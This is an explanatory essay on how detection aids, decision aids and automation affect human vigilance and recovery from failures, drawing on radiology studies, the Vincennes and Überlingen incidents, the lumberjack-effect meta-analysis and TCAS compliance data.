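*Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect in one of three radiologists. Each read 180 chest X-rays, 120 of which showed a single nodule or mass, once with boxes that supposedly came from an AI system and once without. The researchers had arranged for the boxes to mark 96 of the 120 lesions and miss the other 24.

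Twelve of the unmarked lesions were on images with no box. One radiologist found eight of these without the aid and two with it. The other two found slightly more with the aid, going from seven to eight and from five to seven. The remaining 12 lesions were on images where a box marked the wrong spot. The study's totals imply that the radiologist who did worse with the aid found eight of these without it and none with it.

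This radiologist's overall sensitivity, the share of all lesions found, still rose from 79.2% to 80.8%. With the boxes, the radiologist found 16 more of the marked lesions and 14 fewer of the unmarked ones. A hospital that tracked only overall sensitivity would have recorded a small improvement and not noticed that the radiologist had almost stopped finding lesions the aid had not marked.

With only three readers, the study cannot show how common this is. All three also read with the boxes first, so practice may have affected the comparison. Eye tracking showed that on correctly marked images, the radiologists looked at about 10 percentage points more of the lungs with the boxes than without, so the boxes do not seem to simply narrow the search. Matsumoto and colleagues contrast this with a mammography study in which readers with AI support looked at less of the breast but were more accurate.

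Wrong marks can mislead people too, but experience seems to protect against them. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans for bulges in arteries. When the AI marked a bulge that wasn't there, the share of "unremarkable" ratings fell from 63.3% to 23.3% among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63.3% among very experienced ones. Expertise probably helps less when the AI leaves something unmarked, because the expert has no mark to examine and reject.

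### The USS Vincennes

On July 3, 1988, the U.S. cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft and displayed data about them, but the crew had to identify them. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony.

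| | What the system held | What crew members reported |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Only transponder code 6760, which the airport tower had assigned to the flight | An Iranian F-14 fighter, based on a military code |
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, to about 12,950 feet at launch | Descending, with several recalling about 7,800 feet |
| Speed at launch | About 385 knots | As high as 445 knots |

The military code probably came from another aircraft. The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. As the airliner left, an operator selected it on his console, which aimed a transponder reader at the airport. The reader did not follow the airliner automatically, and the operator did not re-aim it for almost 90 seconds. Investigators concluded that a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the code and that unusual atmospheric conditions could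 have carried the signal to the ship.

The operator announced a possible F-14, and a colleague labeled the track an F-14 on the ship's large screens. From then on, the display showed an F-14, but only because a crew member had typed in that label.

The mistake about altitude was harder to explain. The large screens could not show altitude in real time, so the crew had to read it as a number on their own consoles. In the last minute before launch, one operator repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending, although his console would have shown it climbing. Investigators suggested that he had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack he expected, or had confused altitude with range. The captain's air-warfare adviser passed on the reports without checking the readout in front of him.

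The captain was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after first learning of the aircraft. One officer called out that it might be a commercial flight, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him. The captain of the USS Sides, a nearby frigate, judged that the same aircraft was not a threat.

According to the inquiry, the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. The senior officers who reviewed the findings disagreed about how much the errors mattered. General George Crist thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe doubted that it had settled the matter, given the other uncertainties and how little time was left. He also doubted that the mistaken F-14 identification had changed the outcome, because the crew would have treated an unidentified aircraft as a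 possible attacker anyway. The military was investigating itself, and it could not recover what the captain and his adviser had called up on their consoles.

The Vincennes's radar was accurate and the correct altitude was available on the consoles, so the incident is a poor example of a computer mistaking an airliner for a fighter. But the equipment made it easy to attach a stray code to the wrong aircraft and hard for the captain to see at a glance that the airliner was climbing. The inquiry recommended looking at ways to make the code reader follow the selected aircraft and to add altitude to the large screens.

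### What perception aids add

People miss a lot when they search images without software. *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream* cites estimates that 24% to 36% of missed targets in mammography were in areas the radiologist never searched. Software can catch some of what people miss. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, which covered 3,902 examinations and 176 brain bleeds, the algorithms flagged 24 bleeds that the first radiologist had missed, including eight that the second radiologist had also missed.

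An aid can help even if it is no better than the person using it. The AI in *Evaluation of the performance of radiologists assisted by AI* found 71.0% of liver metastases by itself and did not outperform radiologists. It still raised their sensitivity, without increasing false positives, when they were looking only for suspected metastases.

Defenders of these aids also argue that a person can always look past the marks, because the raw information remains available. A study of capsule endoscopy, in which patients swallow a small camera, shows both the benefit of an aid and the weakness of this defence. In *Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy* (Miyazono, Umeno and colleagues, 2026), two specialists each read 249 videos, and for each video one had AI boxes and the other did not. With AI, the specialists found 98.8% of 1,550 lesions, compared with 86.4%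 without it, and took about four minutes less per video. Yet 63.4% of the boxes were false, so frequent false alarms need not make an aid useless if people can dismiss them quickly.

The readers with AI reviewed the whole video, not just the flagged frames, but the AI had flagged every lesion they recorded. It may have left them almost nothing else to find, since they missed only 18 lesions that the other reader had recorded. Still, these results provide no evidence that they would catch the AI's omissions. The study counted only lesions that at least one reader had recorded, so the totals exclude any that both missed.

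Patients are better off with 18 missed lesions than with the 211 missed without AI, and overall detection is the right measure for deciding whether to use the aid. A different measure, the share of the software's missed lesions that the reader catches, is needed to judge whether the reader is an effective safeguard against the aid's errors. That safeguard would matter if the software became less accurate, for instance with a new type of camera.

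People do not always defer to machines. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, when the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from AI as if it came from a person. Final accuracy was still lower with AI as the first reader (80.8% against 85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms.

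These studies may make people look more vigilant than they would be at work, because targets were common. The breast screening study deliberately included extra cancers, two-thirds of Matsumoto and colleagues' X-rays showed a lesion, and 85.5% of the endoscopy cases had at least one. A reader who expects to find something has more reason to keep looking than one who expects a single threat in 1,000 cases.

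One way to preserve a person's own search is to show the software's marks only after the person has finished looking. Radiologists call this second-reader use, and it saves less time than showing the marks from the start. Another way is to mark every place a target could be, not just the likely ones. *Errors in visual search* examines how such cues reduce errors, including by directing people to places they would otherwise have skipped. Marking every place works only if the software can list them all, which is easier for letters on a screen than for mines on a seabed.

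## Experiments on the step from informing to recommending

When a machine only informs people, they work out what to do themselves. Some researchers argue that once it also recommends an action, people cope much worse when it fails. If so, human control weakens most at a step where EASA's scale still lists the user's authority as "full".

The best-known evidence is a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, published in 2014. It found that more automation improves performance and lowers workload while the automation works, but that people who had more of it do worse when it fails. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this pattern the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall harder. Three of the four researchers who wrote that paper had also worked on the meta-analysis.

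The meta-analysis also reported that people's performance after a failure suffered most in experiments where automation went from supporting analysis to supporting action. In those experiments, the correlation between the degree of automation and that performance was −.90, close to the lowest possible value of −1. But that figure comes from only two experiments, and neither shows that people did worse when the machine went from diagnosing to recommending.

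### How the meta-analysis combined 18 experiments

The experiments used very different tasks, and few reported effect sizes, so the researchers used rankings. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and again by how well people performed. Two conditions tied on performance unless the difference between them was statistically significant.

Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree. It compares every possible pair of conditions. A pair is concordant if the more automated condition has the better result, and discordant if it has the worse one. Allowing for ties, the formula is:

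τ = (C − D) / √(A × P)

C and D are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs. A is the number of pairs that differ in degree of automation, and P is the number that differ in performance. Tau runs from +1, when the rankings match exactly, to −1, when one reverses the other.

Suppose an experiment compares an aid that diagnoses a fault, one that also recommends a repair, and one that also carries out the repair. When the aids stop working, people who used the first two perform equally well, and people who used the third perform worse. All three pairs of aids differ in automation, but only two differ in performance, and in both of those the more automated aid has the worse result. Kendall's tau is therefore −2 / √(3 × 2), or −.82. The correlation is strongly negative even though performance did not drop between diagnosing and recommending.

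The researchers averaged tau across experiments and tested whether each average differed from zero:

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +.51 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −.24 |

These averages support the idea of a trade-off but are weak evidence of its size. An experiment with only two conditions can score only −1, 0 or +1, so a small but statistically significant difference counts as much as a large one.

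In the meta-analysis, return-to-manual performance covers only automation that stops. If the automation kept running but gave wrong advice, the meta-analysis counted following that advice as a sign of poor situation awareness. An experiment could therefore find serious harm from wrong advice without affecting the return-to-manual average.

### Where the −.90 comes from

After calculating the overall averages in the meta-analysis, the researchers found that the trade-off was stronger when automation moved from information to action. The participants' expertise, the number of tasks they had to juggle and the design of the displays made no clear difference. In the six experiments that compared automation on both sides of that step, the averages were +.68 for routine performance and −.90 for return-to-manual performance. The researchers concluded that people are much more vulnerable to failures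 once automation relieves them of choosing an action.

Separate groups ran four of the six experiments. Crocoll and Coury (1990) compared information with recommendations, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) studied airline pilots dealing with ice, Rovira and colleagues (2007) studied command-and-control decisions, and Cummings and Mitchell (2007) studied people supervising several drones. One team at the Berlin Institute of Technology ran the other two. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) compared three aids for managing faults, and the team's earlier experiment was similar but tested sleep-deprived people.

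The meta-analysis printed the tau values for each experiment, so it is possible to check the averages:

| Experiment | Routine performance | Return-to-manual performance | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crocoll and Coury | +.71 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Sarter and Schroeder | +1.00 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Rovira and colleagues | +.84 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Cummings and Mitchell | 0 | Not reported | 0 |
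| Berlin, sleep loss | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0 |
| Manzey and colleagues | +.91 | −.82 | −.71 |
| Average | +.74 | −.91 | −.24 |

Of the experiments that crossed the step from information to action, only the two Berlin experiments have a return-to-manual value, and their average accounts for the published −.90. The other seven experiments in the meta-analysis that measured return-to-manual performance did not cross that step. They average −.17, which would not differ significantly from zero under the meta-analysis's own test.

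The same three people ran both Berlin experiments on the same simulator, so the two are not independent. Onnasch and Manzey also worked on the meta-analysis. This means no other group's data support the −.90.

The routine values average +.74 rather than the published +.68. The reason is unclear, but the discrepancy doesn't affect the argument. The situation awareness column matters more, because the meta-analysis proposed that choosing actions for themselves keeps people aware of the situation, which helps them when the automation fails. If so, awareness should fall most in experiments that cross this step. The three of these experiments that measured awareness average −.24, a slightly smaller loss than the −.29 for all eleven experiments, but three values are too few to settle the question.

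### The two Berlin experiments

Manzey and colleagues trained 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. The system controlled oxygen, cabin pressure and temperature by itself until a component such as a valve or sensor broke. The student then had to identify the fault and order the right repair. The repair took 60 seconds, during which the student had to keep the affected part of the system stable by hand.

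The experiment had five 40-minute blocks, with six ordinary faults in each. One group of 14 worked without help throughout. Each of the other three groups worked by hand in the first block, used one kind of aid for the next three, and worked by hand again in the fifth. Comparing the first and fifth blocks shows how well the students worked without the aid before and after two hours of using it.

| Aid | What it did | Average time to identify a fault with the aid | Manual control of oxygen afterwards, compared with before | Students who followed a wrong diagnosis |
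|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing | Named the fault | 28.3 seconds | Better | 6 of 14 |
| Recommending | Named the fault and listed the actions needed | 28.5 seconds | Better | 7 of 14 |
| Executing | Named the fault, listed the actions and carried them out if the student approved | 20.9 seconds | Slightly worse | 5 of 14 |

While the aids were working, the students with the executing aid performed best. They also kept the oxygen level within its limits better than the other groups, as expected when a machine does the stabilising.

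After the aids were removed, all three groups diagnosed faults as accurately as before, and faster. The only sign of harm was in controlling the oxygen level. Students who had used the diagnosing or recommending aid had improved at this with practice, while those who had used the executing aid had not. The difference was statistically significant when Manzey and colleagues compared the diagnosing and recommending groups together with the executing group. They described the evidence as weak.

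This pattern matches the worked example above and gives the same tau of −.82. The recommending aid did no measurable harm compared with the diagnosing aid. Students who used it still had to stabilise the system by hand, so they kept practising. Students who used the executing aid lost that practice and then had trouble stabilising the system themselves, much as Bainbridge would predict.

The sleep-loss experiment used the same simulator with 32 students, half with the diagnosing aid and half with the executing aid. Each student took part once during the day and once at night after more than 20 hours awake. When they had to return to manual work, the students who had used the executing aid did considerably worse at night than by day, but those who had used the diagnosing aid did not.

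The statistical evidence for this difference was borderline for the speed of identifying faults (p = .05) and weaker for oxygen control. More importantly, the experiment tested a machine that diagnoses and one that acts, but none that recommends, so it cannot show which step caused the trouble.

Together, the two experiments suggest that people can lose some of their ability to act after a machine has been acting for them, particularly if they are tired. Recommendations might also make people worse at taking over, but the −.90 figure is not evidence that they do.

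### When the machine gives wrong advice

It is obvious when a machine stops working, but people have to detect wrong advice themselves. At the end of the fourth block in the 2012 experiment, the aid misdiagnosed a fault for the first time. Of the 42 students using an aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis. Only one of the 14 students without an aid misdiagnosed the same fault.

The type of aid made no significant difference. A diagnosis alone misled nearly half the people who saw it, and there is no sign that the recommending or executing aid was much worse. With only 14 students in each group, though, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

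The students had practised diagnosing faults for hours, and the researchers had warned them to check the aid's diagnoses. Most did. Eleven of the 18 who made the mistake had opened all the readings they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong, so an employer who audited which screens they opened would have concluded that they had done their job. Students who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who missed it looked for about as long as they had when the aid was right. Manzey and colleagues suspected that these students were looking without taking in what they saw.

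In a follow-up with 88 students, the same researchers found that a failure by the aid affected people more than a run of correct diagnoses. In the sleep-loss experiment, surprisingly, fewer students followed a wrong diagnosis at night (1 of 16) than during the day (7 of 16). The tired students checked more of the relevant readings, perhaps because they knew they were likely to make mistakes. Again, it made no difference whether the aid only diagnosed or also acted.

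Sarter and Schroeder did find that wrong advice harmed performance more when it included a recommendation. In their experiment, which Manzey and colleagues summarise, one aid told pilots whether ice had formed on the wings or the tail, and another also recommended a response. Both aids helped when they were right. When the aids were wrong, pilots who had them did worse than pilots with no aid, often following the aid even though the aircraft's movement contradicted it.

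Rovira and colleagues found that wrong advice in command-and-control decisions reduced accuracy most when the aid recommended a specific decision as the best one. *Workload-Matched Adaptive Automation Support of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing Stages* (Kaber, Prinzel and colleagues, 2002) describes a similar result from Crocoll and Coury. When the automation was unreliable, people who received only information did better than people who received recommendations, either alone or alongside the information.

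These three experiments are better evidence of a problem at the recommending step than the −.90, which does not include them. They come from three separate groups, and one tested professional pilots. The Berlin results count against them, but the Berlin task may have been poorly suited to detecting the effect. All three aids gave the same wrong diagnosis, and the recommended actions followed from it. A student who believed the diagnosis would probably have chosen the wrong repair anyway, so the recommendation could add little harm. Pilots who misread the icing condition might still have thought more carefully about how to respond if the aid had not proposed a response.

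### Whether deciding or acting is the harder step to recover from

Results from other experiments differ on which step causes the most trouble. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, the laboratory study in which awareness rose when the machine chose among options, also tested what happened when the automation failed. Its 30 participants benefited most from having the machine carry out actions, but only while the automation worked. After a failure, those who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well.

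In the meta-analysis, this experiment has a return-to-manual tau of +.03, which suggests that the degree of automation made almost no difference. But the experiment tested many ways of dividing the work, and ranking them all on a single scale hides the harm from automating action. The same could be true of other experiments in the average.

An earlier study by Endsley and Kiris (1995) had a similar result. As Manzey and colleagues describe it, people took longer to make planning decisions after they lost an automated adviser, and the slowdown was greatest in a group whose system resembled the executing aid in Berlin.

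But another experiment on the life-support simulator, by Lorenz and colleagues (2002), found the opposite. People whose aid had acted automatically unless they vetoed it did better after a breakdown than people whose aid had only recommended actions. They had also spent more time checking the aid's diagnoses. However, the veto gave them a fixed period to check, while users of the recommending aid were under different time pressure. Participants also improved a lot with practice, so Manzey and colleagues thought the result was hard to interpret.

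In the NASA study, Kaber and colleagues tried to separate the four functions more cleanly. Most experiments add functions one after another, so an aid that acts also diagnoses and recommends. Kaber and colleagues instead automated one function at a time and held the others fixed, testing students in a simulation based on air traffic control. The automation was adaptive, switching on and off during the task to match the participant's workload.

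People adapted better when the machine gathered information or carried out actions than when it analysed information or made decisions. This supports the view that automating judgment is a problem. But people had difficulty with automated analysis as well as automated decisions, so the critical step would be from gathering information to analysing it. The result also suggests that people cope relatively well with automated action, at least when they still make the decisions and regularly get the work back from the machine.

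Kaber and colleagues also cite an air traffic control study by Laois and Giannacourou (1995), in which performance fell when automation predicted conflicts between aircraft or advised on clearances, particularly at high levels of automation. Laois and Giannacourou surveyed expert controllers, who wanted automation only for gathering data and communicating.

Some evidence supports leaving the last decision to a person even when a machine has done everything before it. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer found and identified targets, and either the pilot or the computer controlled the release of the weapon. Pilots who kept control of the release responded faster on a monitoring task than pilots under full automation. The study compared approving an action with watching it, so it does not show whether recommendations are harmful.

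Combining all these results into one ranking of dangerous steps would be a mistake, because the reasons people struggle depend on how the automation fails. Most of the evidence suggests that people struggle when automation stops because they have not been acting. Wrong advice causes problems because people have accepted the automation's judgment, which can begin with a diagnosis. A recommendation sometimes makes this worse.

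### What happened with licensed nuclear operators

Most of these participants were students. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis tested anyone other than students. One of the four tested military personnel on a task outside their expertise. Only one of the four, a study of air traffic controllers, measured return-to-manual performance, and it found no effect of the degree of automation.

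Students can sometimes stand in for expert operators. *Novices as models of expert operators*, which draws on experiments at a US nuclear regulator's test facility, concludes that students can help identify safety concerns related to workload. But workload is only one part of the lumberjack effect, and experts may recover from failures differently because they have more skill to fall back on.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested how the degree of automation affected licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale control room simulator. Eight crews worked through realistic scenarios with four degrees of automation in their operating procedures, from manual to highly automated. In each scenario, a valve in the reactor's pressure relief system stuck open. The crews had to notice the problem and close another valve to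 stop the plant from losing coolant. Later events, including an automatic shutdown of the reactor, made the stuck valve matter again.

The crews' situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, which had no significant effect on their workload or on how they handled the failure. Under the lumberjack effect, crews with more automation would have had a lower workload, less situation awareness and more trouble with the failure.

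This was the second of two experiments on automated procedures. Jamieson and Skraaning also describe the first in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*. In that experiment, automation made routine work more efficient but had no effect on situation awareness, workload or performance after a failure. Its participants were mostly engineers who worked alone, and they didn't have to use the automated procedures, so it is weaker evidence about professional crews.

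Wickens and colleagues raised five objections to the second experiment. Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), maintaining their sceptical conclusions, and returned to the argument in 2024.

1. Wickens and colleagues argued that the wrong thing had failed. The valve broke, but the procedure system did not, and a working assistant may well help people deal with a broken valve. Jamieson and Skraaning responded that the stuck valve also stopped the automation, because it could not move to the next step of the procedure.

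2. The measure of situation awareness asked operators, after the scenario, how important various readings had been. Wickens and colleagues objected that someone can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the measure grew out of earlier work on where operators look, and that pausing a realistic scenario to ask questions would disrupt it.

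3. The operators themselves reported more difficulty staying in the loop as automation increased, and this result was statistically significant. Wickens and colleagues thought it deserved more weight. Jamieson and Skraaning thought it might reflect unfamiliarity with the new system or a dislike of automation.

4. Eight crews may have been too few to detect a difference. Jamieson and Skraaning conceded that the statistical power might have been low, so they added data from two more scenarios. They calculated the power of this larger analysis at .94, and it still showed no effect on response time or task performance.

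5. The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare the benefits of automation with its costs. Jamieson and Skraaning had acknowledged this gap in their original paper.

The objection about situation awareness seems right. The experiment probably shows that operators knew which readings mattered, not that they better understood what the plant was doing. The missing routine measure matters less, because it does not explain why the crews with more automation handled the failure just as well. The larger analysis also makes it harder to attribute the result to a small sample.

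The dispute about what failed is harder to settle because the two sides define automation failure differently. Operators may not care whether the fault is in the software or in the valve it depends on if the automation stops either way. But an automated procedure that stops at a stuck valve is much easier to doubt than one that recommends the wrong step with no sign of uncertainty, and the experiment did not test wrong recommendations.

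It may not test the step from informing to recommending either. A procedure tells operators what to do next, even if they carry out each step by hand. Automating it seems mainly to change who performs and checks the steps. The result therefore counts against a general rule that more automation makes failures worse, but it provides little evidence about recommendations.

### The exchange since 2020

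In a talk for NASA, *The higher the tree, the harder it falls*, Wickens (2021) continued to defend the lumberjack effect, citing experiments with a robotic arm and an imperfect aid for air traffic controllers. The argument with Jamieson and Skraaning resumed in 2024, when a journal published 15 commentaries on their attempt to classify the ways automation fails.

A researcher who had worked on *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* wrote one of the commentaries. She repeated most of the five objections but accepted that the stuck valve was a realistic failure. She also argued that the crews would have expected trouble after the first scenario, and that they had no competing tasks to distract them from the automation. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that they had randomised the order of the conditions. They also said the crews faced several problems at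 once, and that many did not find or reuse the simple solution to the stuck valve.

The same commentary cites a review of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation. In 58% of them, pilots were out of the loop or had lost situation awareness. This is good evidence that experienced professionals have these problems outside the laboratory. But it doesn't show that more automation makes the problems worse, because the review did not compare those flights with similar flights that had less automation. The review also does not separate aids that recommend from systems that act.

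Both sides agreed that automation in laboratory experiments usually fails suddenly and for no apparent reason, while real failures often begin with a faulty sensor, a hidden mode or a situation the designers did not foresee. Another commentator noted that operators at work learn when their automation is likely to be wrong, but participants in an experiment usually cannot because the errors are random. Participants could therefore look either worse or better than professionals, depending on whether the professionals' expectations are accurate.

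Later research on nuclear procedures has focused on other outcomes. Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant*, studied how automation affects workload and trust. Both could influence how carefully operators check a recommendation, but neither shows whether operators would catch a wrong one.

All 18 experiments in the meta-analysis predate decision aids built on large language models. The Berlin aids displayed a short diagnosis and, at most, a list of actions. A language model can also generate arguments for its recommendation and answer questions about it, which might help a person find a mistake or might make the mistake more convincing.

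A direct test would give two groups of professionals the same mistaken analysis from a model, add a recommended action for only one group, and compare how often each group catches the mistake. It would also need cases in which the analysis is correct and only the recommendation is wrong. For example, a doctor shown a correct diagnosis of sepsis might choose the right antibiotic without help but accept the wrong one if the software recommends it.

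## Aircraft collision avoidance as warning, advice and automatic action

The system that helps aircraft avoid each other usually gives sound advice, but airline pilots often respond to it too weakly or not at all. This is nearly the opposite of the problem in the experiments on decision aids, where people made mistakes by following wrong advice.

EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), a handbook from Europe's air traffic organisation, describes three stages of the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). TCAS I warns of nearby aircraft and leaves any manoeuvre to the pilot. TCAS II also recommends a manoeuvre. On many Airbus aircraft, the autopilot can fly that manoeuvre by itself. On EASA's scale, these stages would be roughly levels 1A, 1B and 2A.

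### How TCAS II chooses its advice

TCAS II sends radio signals to the transponders of other aircraft. The replies contain their altitudes, and the time each reply takes gives the distance. About once a second, TCAS II estimates the time to closest approach:

time = distance / closing speed

An alert based on time gives a crew as much notice of a fast jet as of a slow propeller plane. But if two aircraft are one nautical mile apart and closing at 10 knots, dividing distance by closing speed gives six minutes, even though a slight turn could bring them together much sooner. TCAS II therefore subtracts D²/distance from the distance before dividing, where D is a safety margin of up to 1.1 nautical miles. With the largest margin, the result in this example is negative, which counts as too close.

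When the time to closest approach falls below a threshold, and the aircraft are at similar altitudes or soon will be, the crew hears "Traffic, traffic". This traffic advisory prompts them to look for the other aircraft and get ready to act. If the danger grows, they hear a resolution advisory such as "Climb, climb". Between 20,000 and 42,000 feet, the thresholds are 48 seconds for the traffic advisory and 35 seconds for the resolution advisory.

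TCAS II projects the effect of climbing and of descending at 1,500 feet per minute, and normally picks the direction that gives more vertical separation. It then selects the mildest advisory in that direction that still achieves a minimum separation. If both aircraft have TCAS II, the two units coordinate over a data link so that one aircraft goes up and the other goes down. TCAS II repeats the calculation every second and can strengthen, weaken or reverse its advice.

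All these projections assume a standard pilot, who starts to respond after five seconds and changes the aircraft's vertical speed at a quarter of *g*, the acceleration due to gravity.

### One encounter in numbers

Suppose two airliners are flying straight at each other at 35,000 feet, closing at 900 knots, or a quarter of a nautical mile per second. The traffic advisory comes when they are about 12 nautical miles apart. Thirteen seconds later, at about 9 nautical miles, one crew gets an advisory to climb and the other to descend.

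A climb of 1,500 feet per minute is 25 feet per second. The standard pilot takes five seconds to react and about three more to reach that rate, by which time the aircraft has climbed 39 feet. It climbs another 672 feet in the remaining 27 seconds, for a total of about 710. TCAS II is designed to provide at least 600 feet of vertical separation at this altitude.

| Response to the climb advisory | Height gained by closest approach |
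|---|---|
| Standard: 5-second delay, 1,500 feet per minute | 710 feet |
| 10-second delay | 585 feet |
| 15-second delay | 460 feet |
| 5-second delay, but half the climb rate | 365 feet |
| No response | 0 feet |

If both crews respond as assumed, the aircraft pass about 1,420 feet apart. If the crew that should climb instead descends at the same rate as the other, the aircraft stay at the same height as each other and collide. In practice, TCAS II would strengthen the advisory after a poor response, which might prevent the collision.

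### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were on crossing courses at the same altitude over Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late and instructed the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS advised the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's crew followed the advisory, but the Tupolev's crew kept descending as the controller had instructed. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

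The German investigators concluded that the advisories would have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had followed them. They also faulted the controller's late instruction, the staffing that had left him working alone, and the incomplete and partly contradictory international rules on TCAS. The Tupolev's crew had to choose between two instructions within seconds, without a clear rule about which to follow.

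The International Civil Aviation Organization later clarified the rule. According to IATA, the airlines' trade association, pilots must now follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction. Once a crew reports that it is responding to an advisory, controllers must stop giving that aircraft instructions to separate it from others.

TCAS's reliance on fixed assumptions about behaviour also contributed to the accident, according to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025). TCAS based its advisories on the assumption that the Tupolev would climb, and it responded poorly when the aircraft descended. The current version, 7.1, is better at reversing an advisory when both aircraft are moving in the same vertical direction.

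### How often pilots follow the advice

Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, used 12 months of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace to study 1,176 resolution advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. They graded pilots' responses in two ways, leaving out advisories that required no change. The strict method compared the aircraft's vertical speed after eight seconds with the required speed. The other method allowed for reaction time and the time an aircraft needs to change its vertical speed.

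| Response after 8 seconds | Strict method | Allowing for reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 31% |
| None | Not a separate category | 9% |
| Opposite | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% |

The strict figures are better known. In IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, the international federations of pilots and controllers called the trend "alarming" and said that pilots had manoeuvred in the opposite direction in 34% of cases. This figure is misleading because an aircraft that is climbing when its crew is told to level off may still be climbing eight seconds later, and the strict method can count that as an opposite response even if the pilot is already slowing the climb. Even the standard pilot would fail under the strict method, because he or she needs 8.1 seconds to get from level flight to the required descent. The second method is fairer, and IATA planned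 to add it to its data dashboard for airlines in 2025.

But 55% is still low, and results were worse for the most demanding advisories. By the second method, pilots correctly followed 62% to 69% of advisories to level off, but only 30% of advisories to climb and 34% of advisories to descend. In 35 cases, radar showed no response to a climb advisory after eight seconds. Some of these pilots could have just begun to respond, because the radar data updated only every four seconds. But four seconds later, 13 of the advisories had ended and none of the other 22 pilots had started to climb as advised.

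Aircraft seem to end up closer together when pilots respond poorly to advisories. In close encounters, pilots who followed a descend advisory passed the other aircraft with an average vertical separation of 393 feet, compared with 250 feet for those who did not respond. These averages come from only five and nine cases, respectively.

Michalski and Drozdowski did not investigate why pilots failed to comply, but surprise may be one reason. Airline data cited by EUROCONTROL show about one resolution advisory per 3,000 short- and medium-haul flights, so a pilot who makes 500 such flights a year would get one about every six years. Traffic advisories come about once every 14 flights, so nearly all pass without a call to manoeuvre.

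Pilots may also doubt that the advice is necessary. Most resolution advisories tell a crew to level off, typically because the aircraft is approaching its assigned altitude quickly. The crew usually intends to level off there anyway, about 1,000 feet from the other aircraft, but TCAS II does not take that intention into account. A pilot who waits may be right that there was no danger, but EUROCONTROL holds that pilots can't judge this reliably at the time and that only later analysis of the data can determine it.

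The wording of an instruction can matter too. The previous version of TCAS II announced "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" to tell pilots to climb or descend more slowly, but some did the opposite. Version 7.1 replaced this with "Level off, level off".

Most of the failures in the second method were weak responses, and only 1% of pilots moved the wrong way. The crew at Überlingen deliberately followed someone else's instruction, but many of the pilots who responded weakly may have accepted the advice and carried it out poorly. If so, pilots have more trouble carrying out the decision than making it, and automating the manoeuvre should help.

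### When the autopilot flies the advisory

On most aircraft, pilots have to disconnect the autopilot and fly a resolution advisory by hand. Airbus's function lets the autopilot fly it while the crew watches, or the crew can fly it by hand, following guidance on their displays. According to 50skyshades' *Risks from in flight pilot error persist*, a reposted press article, Airbus adopted the technology partly because it worried that pilots would respond too slowly or incorrectly.

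All A350s and A380s have the function, as do A330s built since April 2012 and A320-family aircraft built since February 2017. By September 2021, about a third of A330s and A320-family aircraft were flying with it enabled.

The autopilot starts the manoeuvre within three to five seconds, with a gentler acceleration if it starts sooner. It also adds 200 feet per minute to the required climb or descent. In the encounter above, it would gain 800 to 820 feet, compared with 710 for the standard pilot. This modest improvement comes mostly from the extra 200 feet per minute. The larger benefit should come when the autopilot acts in place of a pilot who would respond late, weakly or not at all.

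There is little direct evidence that it does. EUROCONTROL says only that the function performs as well as manual flying or better "by design". Michalski and Drozdowski found no significant differences in compliance between aircraft types, but they did not separate Airbus aircraft with the function from those without it. A much better test would compare aircraft of the same model with and without the function, and record whether the crew left the autopilot on.

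### How ACAS X computes its advice

ACAS X is a family of systems that succeeds TCAS II. European authorities approved ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, in March 2025. TCAS II relies on many hand-written rules, and changing one can have effects that are hard to predict. ACAS X instead uses a table of numerical penalties that its developers computed in advance.

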